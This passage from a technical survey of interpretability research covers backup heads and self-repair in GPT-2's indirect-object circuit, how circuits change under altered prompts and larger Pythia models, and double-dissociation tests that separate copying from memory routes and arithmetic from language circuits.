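This check came before the formal completeness test, which Wang and colleagues introduced to catch such omissions systematically. They also built a naive circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the backups, the negative name movers and some of the early heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, half of the 26 heads were unnecessary. But when the name movers are removed from both, the full model still does the task, while the naive circuit has no heads to replace them.

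When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit matched the full model much better. It was still incomplete, because a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09 in logit difference, or 87 percent of the original value.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the name movers on their own prompts. The logit difference fell by 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then repeated the test with the backups held at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps preserve the answer. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum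 of their separate effects, as expected of redundant parts.

The backup heads already contribute a little (0.57) in the intact model, where most of the support for the right answer comes from the name movers and the heads that feed them. After the damage, the backups contribute about three times as much. The negative name movers reduce support for the right answer in the intact model but do so less after the damage, and one of them, 10.7, begins to support it.

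Gong and colleagues also tested how well different circuits match the model's response to losing the name movers. The mismatch was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the published circuit. It was 0.24 when they added eight heads chosen by how much each head's effect grew after the removal. A different choice of eight heads did at least as well on this measure, so it is also unsettled which heads are the backups.

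### How much other models repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed the output of one attention layer and measured how the direct contributions of later layers changed. On one prompt, when they removed layer 18's output, layer 20 contributed more and the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

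Some of the compensation came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less when that answer had less support. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues guessed that compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. DeepMind trained its model without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for compensation, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), further training on the IOI task increased the compensation for name mover 9.9. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit create more backups, but does not test this.

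Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts have restored 0.3.

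Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, an open research model, showed partial self-repair on average over a million tokens of text, and other model families gave similar results. But the model may compensate almost completely for a head's removal on one token and hardly at all on another, and sometimes it overcompensates, so that the prediction improves. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

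Part of it requires no spare heads at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A useful head often writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so its removal shortens the stream and reduces the factor to $S'$. Everything that remains is then scaled up:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

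If the original logit is 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term restores 0.3 even though no other head has changed its output. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91 percent of the tokens tested under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. The amount of apparent self-repair therefore depends partly on how researchers remove the head.

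Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of layer normalisation at around 30 percent, but they describe this figure as a share of the removed head's direct effect in their results and as an upper estimate of the share of self-repair in their discussion. In the example above, where the direct effect is 0.5 and self-repair is 0.3, layer normalisation would account for 0.15 on the first reading and at most 0.09 on the second. They treat the number as only a rough indication.

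Layer normalisation explains little of the backup response in the IOI circuit. Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation factors at their original values and removed the name movers again. The backups' effect still grew about 80 percent as much as before, so most of the response comes from changes in the heads' outputs.

Individual MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair. Some neurons normally counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that output is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often offset more than a tenth of the removed head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 percent of the tokens with the most self-repair, so these neurons do not look like a fixed set of backups for one head.

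### Why compensation arises

The response of the negative name movers is the easiest to explain, because it doesn't require any mechanism for detecting damage. These heads lower the score of whatever name earlier heads are already promoting, so removing the name movers also removes the signal that makes them suppress "Mary". *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced the signal they receive from the name movers with one from a prompt with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and "John", whereas they normally attend more to "Mary".

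Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They varied the signal from an important part gradually instead of deleting it. If $\lambda$ is the strength of that signal, a later part's contribution to the answer was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it supports the opposite answer. A part with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, because it contributes less when the signal is strong. If a part has $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.3$, its contribution is 0.2 in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is neutral. The part follows the same rule in both cases, though the increase can look like a backup switching on. The contribution of a true emergency backup would stay constant until the signal fell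 below some level, and then rise.

On a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later units had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all as counterweights. In the larger models, Ahmad and colleagues found that layer normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked. The higher figure from Rushing and Nanda is consistent with this, because swapping in a signal for the opposite answer does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as a deletion does.

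Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation that earlier work had thought unlikely, but their evidence is narrower. They chose the units in the larger models because those units had clear links to words about truth and falsehood, and the relationship is linear only within the normal range of the signal. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not fit. The rule describes how a part responds but doesn't explain why training produces so many counterweights.

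Experiments on another model suggest that suppression and backup respond to different signals. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from Pythia-410M. As they were removed, backup heads contributed more and suppression fell almost to zero. It then left the retrieval heads running but cut their direct connections to selected later heads. The suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to something other than the loss of this direct input.

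Rushing and Nanda offer a possible explanation for the backup heads' behavior. In their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer reduces the error that remains in the residual stream. Several heads can move names, and the first to read the signal that a name is needed moves the name and removes the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. In support, they found that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text, and that they began to do so on the IOI task when the researchers gave them the input that the name movers normally read. Wang and colleagues had also found that most of the backup heads help predict the next token in repeated random sequences.

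On this account, the backup heads are redundant on the IOI task but are regularly used in other tasks, so they are also shared parts. The hypothesis does not cover every kind of head. For example, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have substitutes, although Rushing and Nanda describe the evidence for this as anecdotal.

In many newer models, each layer partly reverses the output of the one before it, even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in five of seven model families in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. The correction develops during pretraining and is larger when the previous layer's output is stronger. Removing a layer should therefore weaken the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. This correction is absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

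### Statistical tests of the published circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applies five tests to six published circuits, including this one. Three are strict and compare a circuit with an ideal. The other two only measure whether it does better than random circuits.

| Test | Question | Result for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Do the circuit and the model each score higher on about half of the prompts? | No, the circuit scores higher on only 24% |
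| Independence | Without the circuit, are the remaining network's scores unrelated to the full model's? | No |
| Minimality | Does every edge matter more than a useless edge would? | No |
| Sufficiency | Is the circuit more faithful than random circuits? | Yes, even random ones with 90% of the model's edges |
| Partial necessity | Does removing it do more harm than removing a random circuit of equal size? | Yes |

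Two circuits that programmers built into small transformers passed all three strict tests. Of the four circuits from trained models, one for repeating earlier text passed two tests, one for completing Python documentation passed one, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. The IOI circuit's failure on the independence test fits the earlier evidence that the circuit is incomplete, since some information relevant to the task remains outside it.

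Shi and colleagues removed the circuit's edges in order, starting with those that mattered least, and could delete about 20 percent of roughly 963 before faithfulness suffered. Some of the deleted edges may be left over from the search for the circuit, but others may serve only the backup heads. Researchers would see this only if they repeated the removals with the name mover heads already gone.

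The positive result on partial necessity deserves some caution. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from altered prompts, removing the IOI circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage its removal causes, because that damage can reflect quirks of the prompts.

### Counting heads with and without backups

The published circuit has 26 heads, 8 of which are backups. Wang and colleagues found the other 18 at work in the intact model, including two that lower the score of the right answer. The backups help to keep the answer right when the name movers fail.

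Whether a circuit's head count includes backups matters when researchers compare tasks. Suppose another task has an 18-head circuit, but nobody has removed its main output heads to look for substitutes. Comparing it with the 26-head circuit would suggest that finding the indirect object takes eight more heads, even though the other task may have just as many backups. For a fair comparison, researchers need to either leave the backups out of both circuits or search for them in both with the same cut-off.

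## The indirect-object circuit under changed prompts and in larger models

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit with one kind of prompt in one small model. Researchers who later looked for it with harder prompts and in larger models generally found larger circuits made of the same types of attention head, so a new method of solving the task does not explain the extra parts.

### Prompts that repeat both names

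The circuit is supposed to find the repeated name and output the other one. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on prompts for which this rule gives no answer. Their DoubleIO prompts add a short clause such as "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual sentence, so both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time, so discarding the most repeated name would leave "John", the wrong answer.

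They generated 200 prompts of each type and traced a new circuit for each variant. The table gives logit differences.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit (110 edges) | New circuit | Edges in new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a higher probability than the other name on both variants. A logit difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" about 89 percent of the two names' combined probability. Surprisingly, the original circuit outperforms the full model, scoring 2.6 times as high on TripleIO.

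This advantage comes from the way researchers test circuits. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit connects the duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated names, to the input only at the second "John". To run the circuit alone, researchers ablate these connections at every other position, including the second "Mary" in the changed prompts. The heads can then detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit suppresses the wrong name every time. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject, John.

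S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favour "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually gets these prompts right.

The new circuits have the same 26 heads as the original. The DoubleIO circuit adds ten edges, two for each of the three duplicate-token heads and the two previous-token heads. These edges give the second "Mary" the same paths that the circuit already had for the second "John". The TripleIO circuit adds another ten for the third "Mary".

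### What the added edges do

All 110 edges of the original circuit also appear in the DoubleIO circuit, which has 120 edges, and in the TripleIO circuit, which has 130. The Jaccard overlaps with the original are therefore 92 percent for DoubleIO and 85 percent for TripleIO, the highest possible for circuits of these sizes.

Some of this containment follows from the method, because one experiment started with the original circuit and restored missing paths. But Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching across the whole model, and the original heads still had the largest effects. No new head had a comparable effect. The reuse of the main heads is therefore a real finding, although path patching in an intact model would miss any backup heads specific to the variants.

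The added edges carry the information that "Mary" is also a repeated name, so the S-inhibition heads partly suppress that name too and the score falls. These edges don't help the model find the right answer, but they belong in the circuit because the full model makes the same mistake. On DoubleIO, adding them brings the circuit's score only slightly closer to the full model's, from 0.60 above it to 0.50 below it. On TripleIO, the error shrinks from 1.95 to 0.25.

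The extra edges also count as extra only if researchers count each token position separately, because the original circuit already has the same connections one name earlier or later in the sentence. An ordinary EAP-IG search counts an edge once for the whole prompt, so it would presumably give all three circuits the same size.

To show that the additions matter only for these variants, researchers would need a control prompt with the same extra clause but a new name, such as "Susan was happy". The original prompts can't serve as the control because they have no words at that position. Researchers could then ablate the ten edges in the full model on both kinds of prompt. If the edges respond specifically to repetition, removing them should raise the score when the clause repeats "Mary" and change little when it mentions "Susan". Researchers could also ablate the same edges on other text with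 repeated words. Duplicate-token heads presumably help there too, in which case the edges are shared parts that the model uses at one more position on DoubleIO prompts.

Existing tests of transfer between prompt types don't settle the matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares seven pairs of IOI variants, including one variant that adds a clause much like DoubleIO's. In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six pairs and in neither direction for the other. Across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, circuits transferred both ways in 3 of 21 comparisons, one way in 14 and neither way in 4.

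Nesting would produce one-way transfer, since the larger circuit should handle the smaller one's prompts but the smaller circuit should not handle the larger one's. Partial overlap can also produce it. These circuits all contain 5 percent of their model's edges, so one cannot strictly contain another. Any nesting would have to be among the edges that each variant actually needs.

The test also counts a circuit as failing only when its score is too low. By that rule, the original IOI circuit would pass on DoubleIO, where it scores 1.29 times as high as the full model. The circuit traced on those prompts scores 0.77 times as high as the full model. A transfer test should also count scores that are too high as failures.

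### Different prompts, different signals

Even when two circuits contain exactly the same heads, those heads can do different things in each. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++. When a head attends from one word to another, ACC++ looks for the signals responsible, where a signal is what one earlier component writes in one direction of the residual stream. It ranks the signals by their estimated effect and removes them in turn until the head's attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals.

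The study used 3,000 prompts, with 15 wordings and two orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording instead. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger Google model, neither name order nor wording separated the circuits cleanly.

Name mover head 9.9 appears in the typical circuit of both GPT-2 groups but receives very different signals in each. When the right answer comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 detects that mark. When the right answer comes first, that mark doesn't help, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them from examples of text in which each signal was strong.

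Different heads also seem to do similar work in the two groups, since head 3.2 in one receives nearly the same signal as head 4.7 in the other. Comparing the circuits by heads alone would count 9.9 as shared and 3.2 and 4.7 as different, which could be misleading in both cases. Franco and colleagues found that the groups became easier to separate as they described the circuits in more detail, first by components, then by edges, and finally by edges together with the direction of each signal.

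The multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same components but partly different signals for indirect-object identification (IOI) prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits differed more between less closely related languages, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

Nainani and colleagues also found that name order affects the full model's logit difference. On DoubleIO it is 2.83 when "Mary" comes first and 1.20 when "John" does, so an average over both orders describes neither group of prompts well. They suspect that the cause is head 2.2, a previous-token head that attends about twice as much to the first name in the prompt as to the second.

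### From 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints from its training on 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance, using at most 5 percent of all edges.

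Larger models tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, 0.90 for Greater-Than, and 0.60 for choosing a pronoun that fits a name.

The IOI mechanism itself stayed much the same. In models with at least 160 million parameters, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each stage of the circuit came from the expected types of head. Name movers and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70 percent of the direct effect on the answer. (Copy-suppression heads lower the score of names that earlier parts of the model already promote.) At the two earlier stages, the expected heads generally accounted for more than 50 percent of the effect. None of these shares changed dramatically once the circuit had formed.

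The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model continued to perform the task. Unlike in GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads help in Pythia, because they mainly lower the wrong name's score. Pythia-160M's circuit also lacks the duplicate-token heads found in GPT-2 small and the larger models.

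### Do roles spread over more heads?

Tigges and colleagues conclude that larger models use more heads for the same job and that these heads do not become more specialised. That would explain how a circuit can grow while its mechanism stays the same. But their count includes MLP blocks and heads of every type, so it does not show which roles gained heads. Their measure of the mechanism doesn't show this either, because it adds up the effects of all heads of a type, so one strong head can score the same as ten weak ones. A direct test would count the heads in each role at each model size and measure how evenly they share the effect.

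The trend for IOI is also weaker than it looks. The main Pythia series has only six models in this size range, and a correlation across six points must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The smallest model, which has the fewest components in its IOI circuit, never learns the task. The averages also include checkpoints from before the models could do the tasks.

A larger graph would make circuits grow somewhat even if the computation were no more spread out. Pythia-70M has 54 attention heads and MLP blocks, and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056. The limit of 5 percent of edges allows about 180 edges in the smaller model and about 80,000 in the larger. Comparing Pythia-410M with Pythia-1B would be useful, because the 1B model has more parameters but fewer components (144, compared with 408). If circuit size follows the number of components, the 1B model should have the smaller circuit.

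Smaller heads are a less likely explanation, since a head's output has 64 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 80 in Pythia-2.8B. But a head's output does shrink relative to the residual stream, from an eighth of its width to a thirty-second, so a larger model might need more heads to have the same effect on the stream.

The fixed threshold of 80 percent could also affect the Pythia trend. Elimadi's comparison of two versions of GPT-2 small reversed between thresholds of 70 and 95 percent, so the trend needs checking at several thresholds. The search may also miss the smallest circuit, because it repeatedly halves the range of possible sizes, which is reliable only if performance rises steadily as the circuit grows. Such errors might explain some of the large fluctuations in circuit size that Tigges and colleagues found within single models during training. Whatever the cause of the fluctuations,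 circuit size can evidently change a lot while the mechanism and performance remain stable, and a correlation across models need not hold within a single model.

Franco and colleagues' circuits give the strongest reason for caution. The researchers compared ACC++ with ACC, an earlier version of the method that picked out signals less precisely. A node here is a component at one token position.

| Task and model | Nodes with ACC | Nodes with ACC++ |
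|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 |
| Pronouns, GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 |
| Pronouns, Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 |

With ACC, the IOI circuit is more than three times as large in Gemma, the larger model, as in GPT-2 small. With ACC++, the two circuits are almost the same size, and on pronouns Gemma's circuit is smaller than GPT-2 small's. Most of the apparent growth on IOI was therefore an artifact of the search.

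This does not refute the Pythia result. ACC++ has to explain where heads attend, not recover 80 percent of the model's performance, and it doesn't trace what feeds the MLP blocks. Gemma-2 2B also has only 234 components, not many more than the 156 in GPT-2 small, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a much larger graph.

If roles do spread across more heads, the effects of the extra heads could add up, as in an ADDER gate, or the heads could substitute for one another, as in an OR gate. Both would raise the head count equally, so researchers would have to remove the heads singly and in groups to tell which arrangement is present.

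### The same model trained again

Heads can differ between training runs even when the model's size stays the same. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained copies of small language models that differed only in their random starting values. They made 50 copies of each design with two, four or eight layers, and five of each 12-layer design, the size of GPT-2 small. They matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy.

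In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity in the middle layers fell further in deeper models. Training with AdamW, which keeps weights from growing too large, made this drop smaller and left the models' performance almost unchanged. The contents of the residual stream were more alike across copies than the heads that write to it.

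In GPT-2 small, the induction and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit lie in the middle layers, where heads are least repeatable. A retrained copy might therefore perform these roles with heads that have no close counterpart in the original. Bali and colleagues did not test this, since they compared attention patterns on general prompts rather than roles in the IOI task. Part of the lower repeatability in these layers may also come from the matching method. Heads in the first and last layers resemble one another more, so a close match is easier to find there.

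Researchers who compare circuits across training runs or model sizes therefore can't match heads by their index, and matching by attention pattern may fail in the middle layers. They have to identify each head's role first, as Tigges and colleagues did, and then compare how many heads have that role.

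## Two trained routes, and arithmetic against language: circuits that are separate

When researchers changed the IOI prompts or moved to larger models, the circuits mostly kept the same kinds of attention head. In other cases, circuits differ because the network uses different parts for different jobs. The clearest example comes from small transformers in which Bayat Makou and colleagues confirmed the difference before searching for circuits.

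The researchers needed a case where the circuits really differ to check their methods. In Pythia models, they had found that the circuits for copying rare and common words contained different edges but worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. They took this as a sign that the models copy both kinds of word in the same way, but this would be weak evidence if their tests couldn't detect a real difference.

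### Copying under one cue, remembering under another

Each prompt in their control task contains a cue, six random tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. Under the copying cue, the right answer is the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence. Under the memory cue, the network must ignore the six tokens and look up the query in a fixed table of 512 entries that it memorised during training. Suppose the six tokens are "cup, fox, map, tin, bell, oak", the query is "map", and the table pairs "map" with "rope". The answer is "tin" under the copying cue and "rope" under the memory cue, although the two prompts differ only in the cue token.

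Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten transformers on this task, each with four layers of four heads, that differed only in their random starting values. Seven learned both rules with at least 99 percent accuracy. The researchers then mean-ablated all the attention heads in the last three layers of each network, and in a separate test all the MLP blocks in those layers. A network passed if ablating one group cost at least 50 percentage points of accuracy under one cue and left the other within 10 points of normal, while ablating the other group did the reverse. Six of the seven passed. One of them gave these accuracies:

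| Ablated parts | Copying | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention heads | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| MLP blocks | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The seventh network also used attention for the memorised table, so the researchers left it out. Training on two rules therefore does not always produce cleanly separate routes.

### Why one ablation would not have been enough

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the standard case, in which damage to one brain area impairs one function but not another, and damage to a second area does the opposite. In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

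A single dissociation is weaker evidence because a difference in difficulty alone can produce it. If the researchers had ablated only the attention heads, they would have seen copying fail and memory survive. That could also happen if both rules used the same machinery and copying needed more of it, because any serious damage would then disrupt copying first. The MLP ablation excludes this explanation because it disrupts memory and spares copying.

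The argument can be made exact. Suppose both rules depend on one shared resource, and let $r$ be the amount that remains after damage. Accuracy on copying is $f(r)$ and accuracy on memory is $g(r)$, and neither falls when $r$ rises. Let $r_A$ be what remains after the attention ablation and $r_M$ what remains after the MLP ablation. Then

$$f(r_A) < f(r_M) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A < r_M, \qquad g(r_M) < g(r_A) \;\Rightarrow\; r_M < r_A .$$

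Both inequalities on the left are true in the table, but the two on the right contradict each other, so a single resource cannot explain the results. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, make the same argument about measures of visual awareness. If one measure rises across conditions while another falls, they cannot both depend monotonically on a single source of information. The argument holds even if both functions are damaged, which is useful because complete sparing is hard to prove.

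Evidence that rules out a single resource does not establish that there are two separate modules. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut trained to map the spellings of words to their meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they made better use of the network's recurrent connections and depended less on its feed-forward connections. Damage to the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more, and damage to the feed-forward connections impaired abstract words more, although both kinds of word used both sets of connections. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and attributes them to chance variation in performance, the extremes of which can look like selective damage.

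The pattern in the two-route networks is unlikely to be due to chance, because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the groups of parts in advance, confirmed the results on separate prompts and found the pattern in six of seven networks. It is also unlikely that the two rules use the same parts unequally in the layers they ablated, at least in the example above, where one rule failed almost completely and the other was almost unharmed. They did not ablate the first layer, and both rules may well depend on it.

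The textbook human example does not fully carry over to language models, where two different impairments do not imply two separate sets of attention heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of heads whose removal makes a model answer like a person with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. The two kinds of lesion shared 517 heads in total. Even without the heads that tied in both rankings, they shared 383, against 156 expected by chance. In one Pythia-6.9B case, removing a single head was enough to produce Wernicke-like answers, and that head was also among the 578 whose removal produced Broca-like ones.

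### Circuits for the two routes

Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran ACDC on the six networks that had passed, three times per cue, with new prompts each time. Circuits from repeated searches under the same cue had a Jaccard overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different cues had an overlap of 0.211, and their accuracy on each other's prompts averaged 0.577. The test has only two possible answers, one from each rule, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

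The researchers also measured transfer efficiency, which is how much the edges specific to one condition help on another condition, as a share of how much they help on the condition they came from. It was −0.056 between the two cues, so the edges specific to one route did not help the other. It had been at least 0.81 between rare and common words. The methods can therefore detect separate routes, at least when the separation is this clear. The researchers point out that competing mechanisms in a pretrained model may be harder to detect.

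The overlap of 0.211 would have been much harder to interpret without the transfer test. The copying circuits had 73 to 91 edges and the memory circuits 29 to 47. For circuits in the middle of those ranges, with 82 and 38 edges, an overlap of 0.211 means about 21 shared edges, more than half of the memory circuit. Most of this sharing is due to chance. If each head counts as a single receiver, a network of this design has only about 200 edges, so random circuits of these sizes would share about 15. The copying circuit cannot do the memory task, but a researcher who looked only at containment might conclude that most of the memory route lies inside the copying route.

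The same tests also show separate circuits for unrelated tasks in pretrained models. The subject–verb agreement circuit scored zero on copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, and copying circuits scored at most 2 percent on agreement in three of them, 7 percent in another and 17 percent in the smallest.

### Why the copying circuit is larger

The copying circuits were about twice as large as the memory circuits, but Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the machinery was separate because the circuits failed on each other's prompts. They could have drawn the same conclusion from circuits of equal size.

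The difference may still reflect the computation. Copying normally requires a previous-token head and a later induction head, like those in the IOI circuit, while using the table only requires transforming the query at its own position. A longer chain across several positions plausibly takes more edges. Some of the extra edges may also belong to redundant heads.

Much of the difference could also come from the unit of counting. An MLP block counts as one component, however much it stores. Each block in these networks has 512 neurons, so a circuit can include the whole table of 512 arbitrary pairs with only a few edges. Counting neurons instead might well make the memory circuit the larger one.

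Both circuits, and so both counts, may be missing some of the parts that read the cue and select a route. The corrupted prompts change the six tokens and the query but keep the cue, so ACDC can delete any edge that carries only the cue.

### Arithmetic and language in five models

Evidence from larger models is less clear, because nobody knows the routes in advance. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, took their question from studies of people with brain damage. Some patients who have lost most of their grammar can still do arithmetic, even with nested expressions, which suggests that the adult brain does not need its language system to calculate.

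Kisako and colleagues compared ten tasks in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They designed the tasks to separate the ability each one needs from the way its prompt looks. One task is to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, another is to calculate the same expression written in words, and a third is to spell the expression out without calculating it. The language tasks include verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", and naming a category ("roses, and other" should lead to "flower").

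They found the circuits with EAP-IG and at first kept the top 2.5 percent of edges for every task. They then ran each circuit on every other task. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit, each column is a task, and 1 means the circuit recovers the full model's score.

| Circuit | Sums | Sums in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Pronouns | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
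| Sums | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronouns | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The two arithmetic circuits are almost interchangeable, although one comes from prompts with digits and the other from prompts with number words. They also have one of the highest Jaccard overlaps in the study, where most overlaps are low. The wording of the prompt therefore does not determine the circuit. Neither arithmetic circuit can do any of the three language tasks.

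The separation is less complete in the other direction. The language circuits recover 23 to 29 percent of the arithmetic score, while the arithmetic circuit itself recovers 60 percent, so the category circuit does almost half as well as the arithmetic circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, the separation holds in both directions. The same three language circuits recover at most 9 percent of the arithmetic score, compared with 41 percent for the arithmetic circuit.

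Kisako and colleagues also compared two tasks about structure, chosen to give language and arithmetic the best chance of sharing parts. In one, the model has to say which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. In the other, it has to find the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. That word is "students" in "many students study", but "study" in "students often study". The circuit for each task barely worked on the other task's prompts, with scores of 0.14 and 0.18 in Qwen3-8B.

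The circuit for choosing the first operation recovered only 24 percent of the arithmetic score. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may solve sums by computing several terms at once or combining many memorised rules of thumb, rather than by working out the order of operations first.

Some of the apparent transfer was an artifact of easy scoring. The verb agreement circuit, which has no obvious connection to multiplication, scored 0.31 on choosing the first operation. The main experiments scored only the first token of each answer, which here is a single number. When the researchers scored the whole answer, such as "2 * 5", most language circuits did worse on this task.

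### When a fixed budget adds spare edges

The spelling circuit in the table seems to contain much of the machinery for arithmetic. The spelling task requires no calculation, but its circuit recovers 48 percent of the arithmetic score, four-fifths of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. The figures are similar in Llama-3.1-8B, where the spelling circuit recovers 41 percent and the arithmetic circuit 58 percent. This could mean that calculation is part of the larger job of processing an expression.

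Kisako and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the spelling circuit was too big. Every task's circuit got 2.5 percent of the model's edges, which is about 40,000 of the roughly 1.6 million in Llama-3.1-8B. That is more than spelling needs, where the circuit reaches 0.98, and too few for arithmetic, where it reaches only 0.60. The surplus in the spelling circuit probably includes edges that process numbers and operators. Both tasks use the same expressions, so these edges probably have a small effect on spelling and rank above edges that have none.

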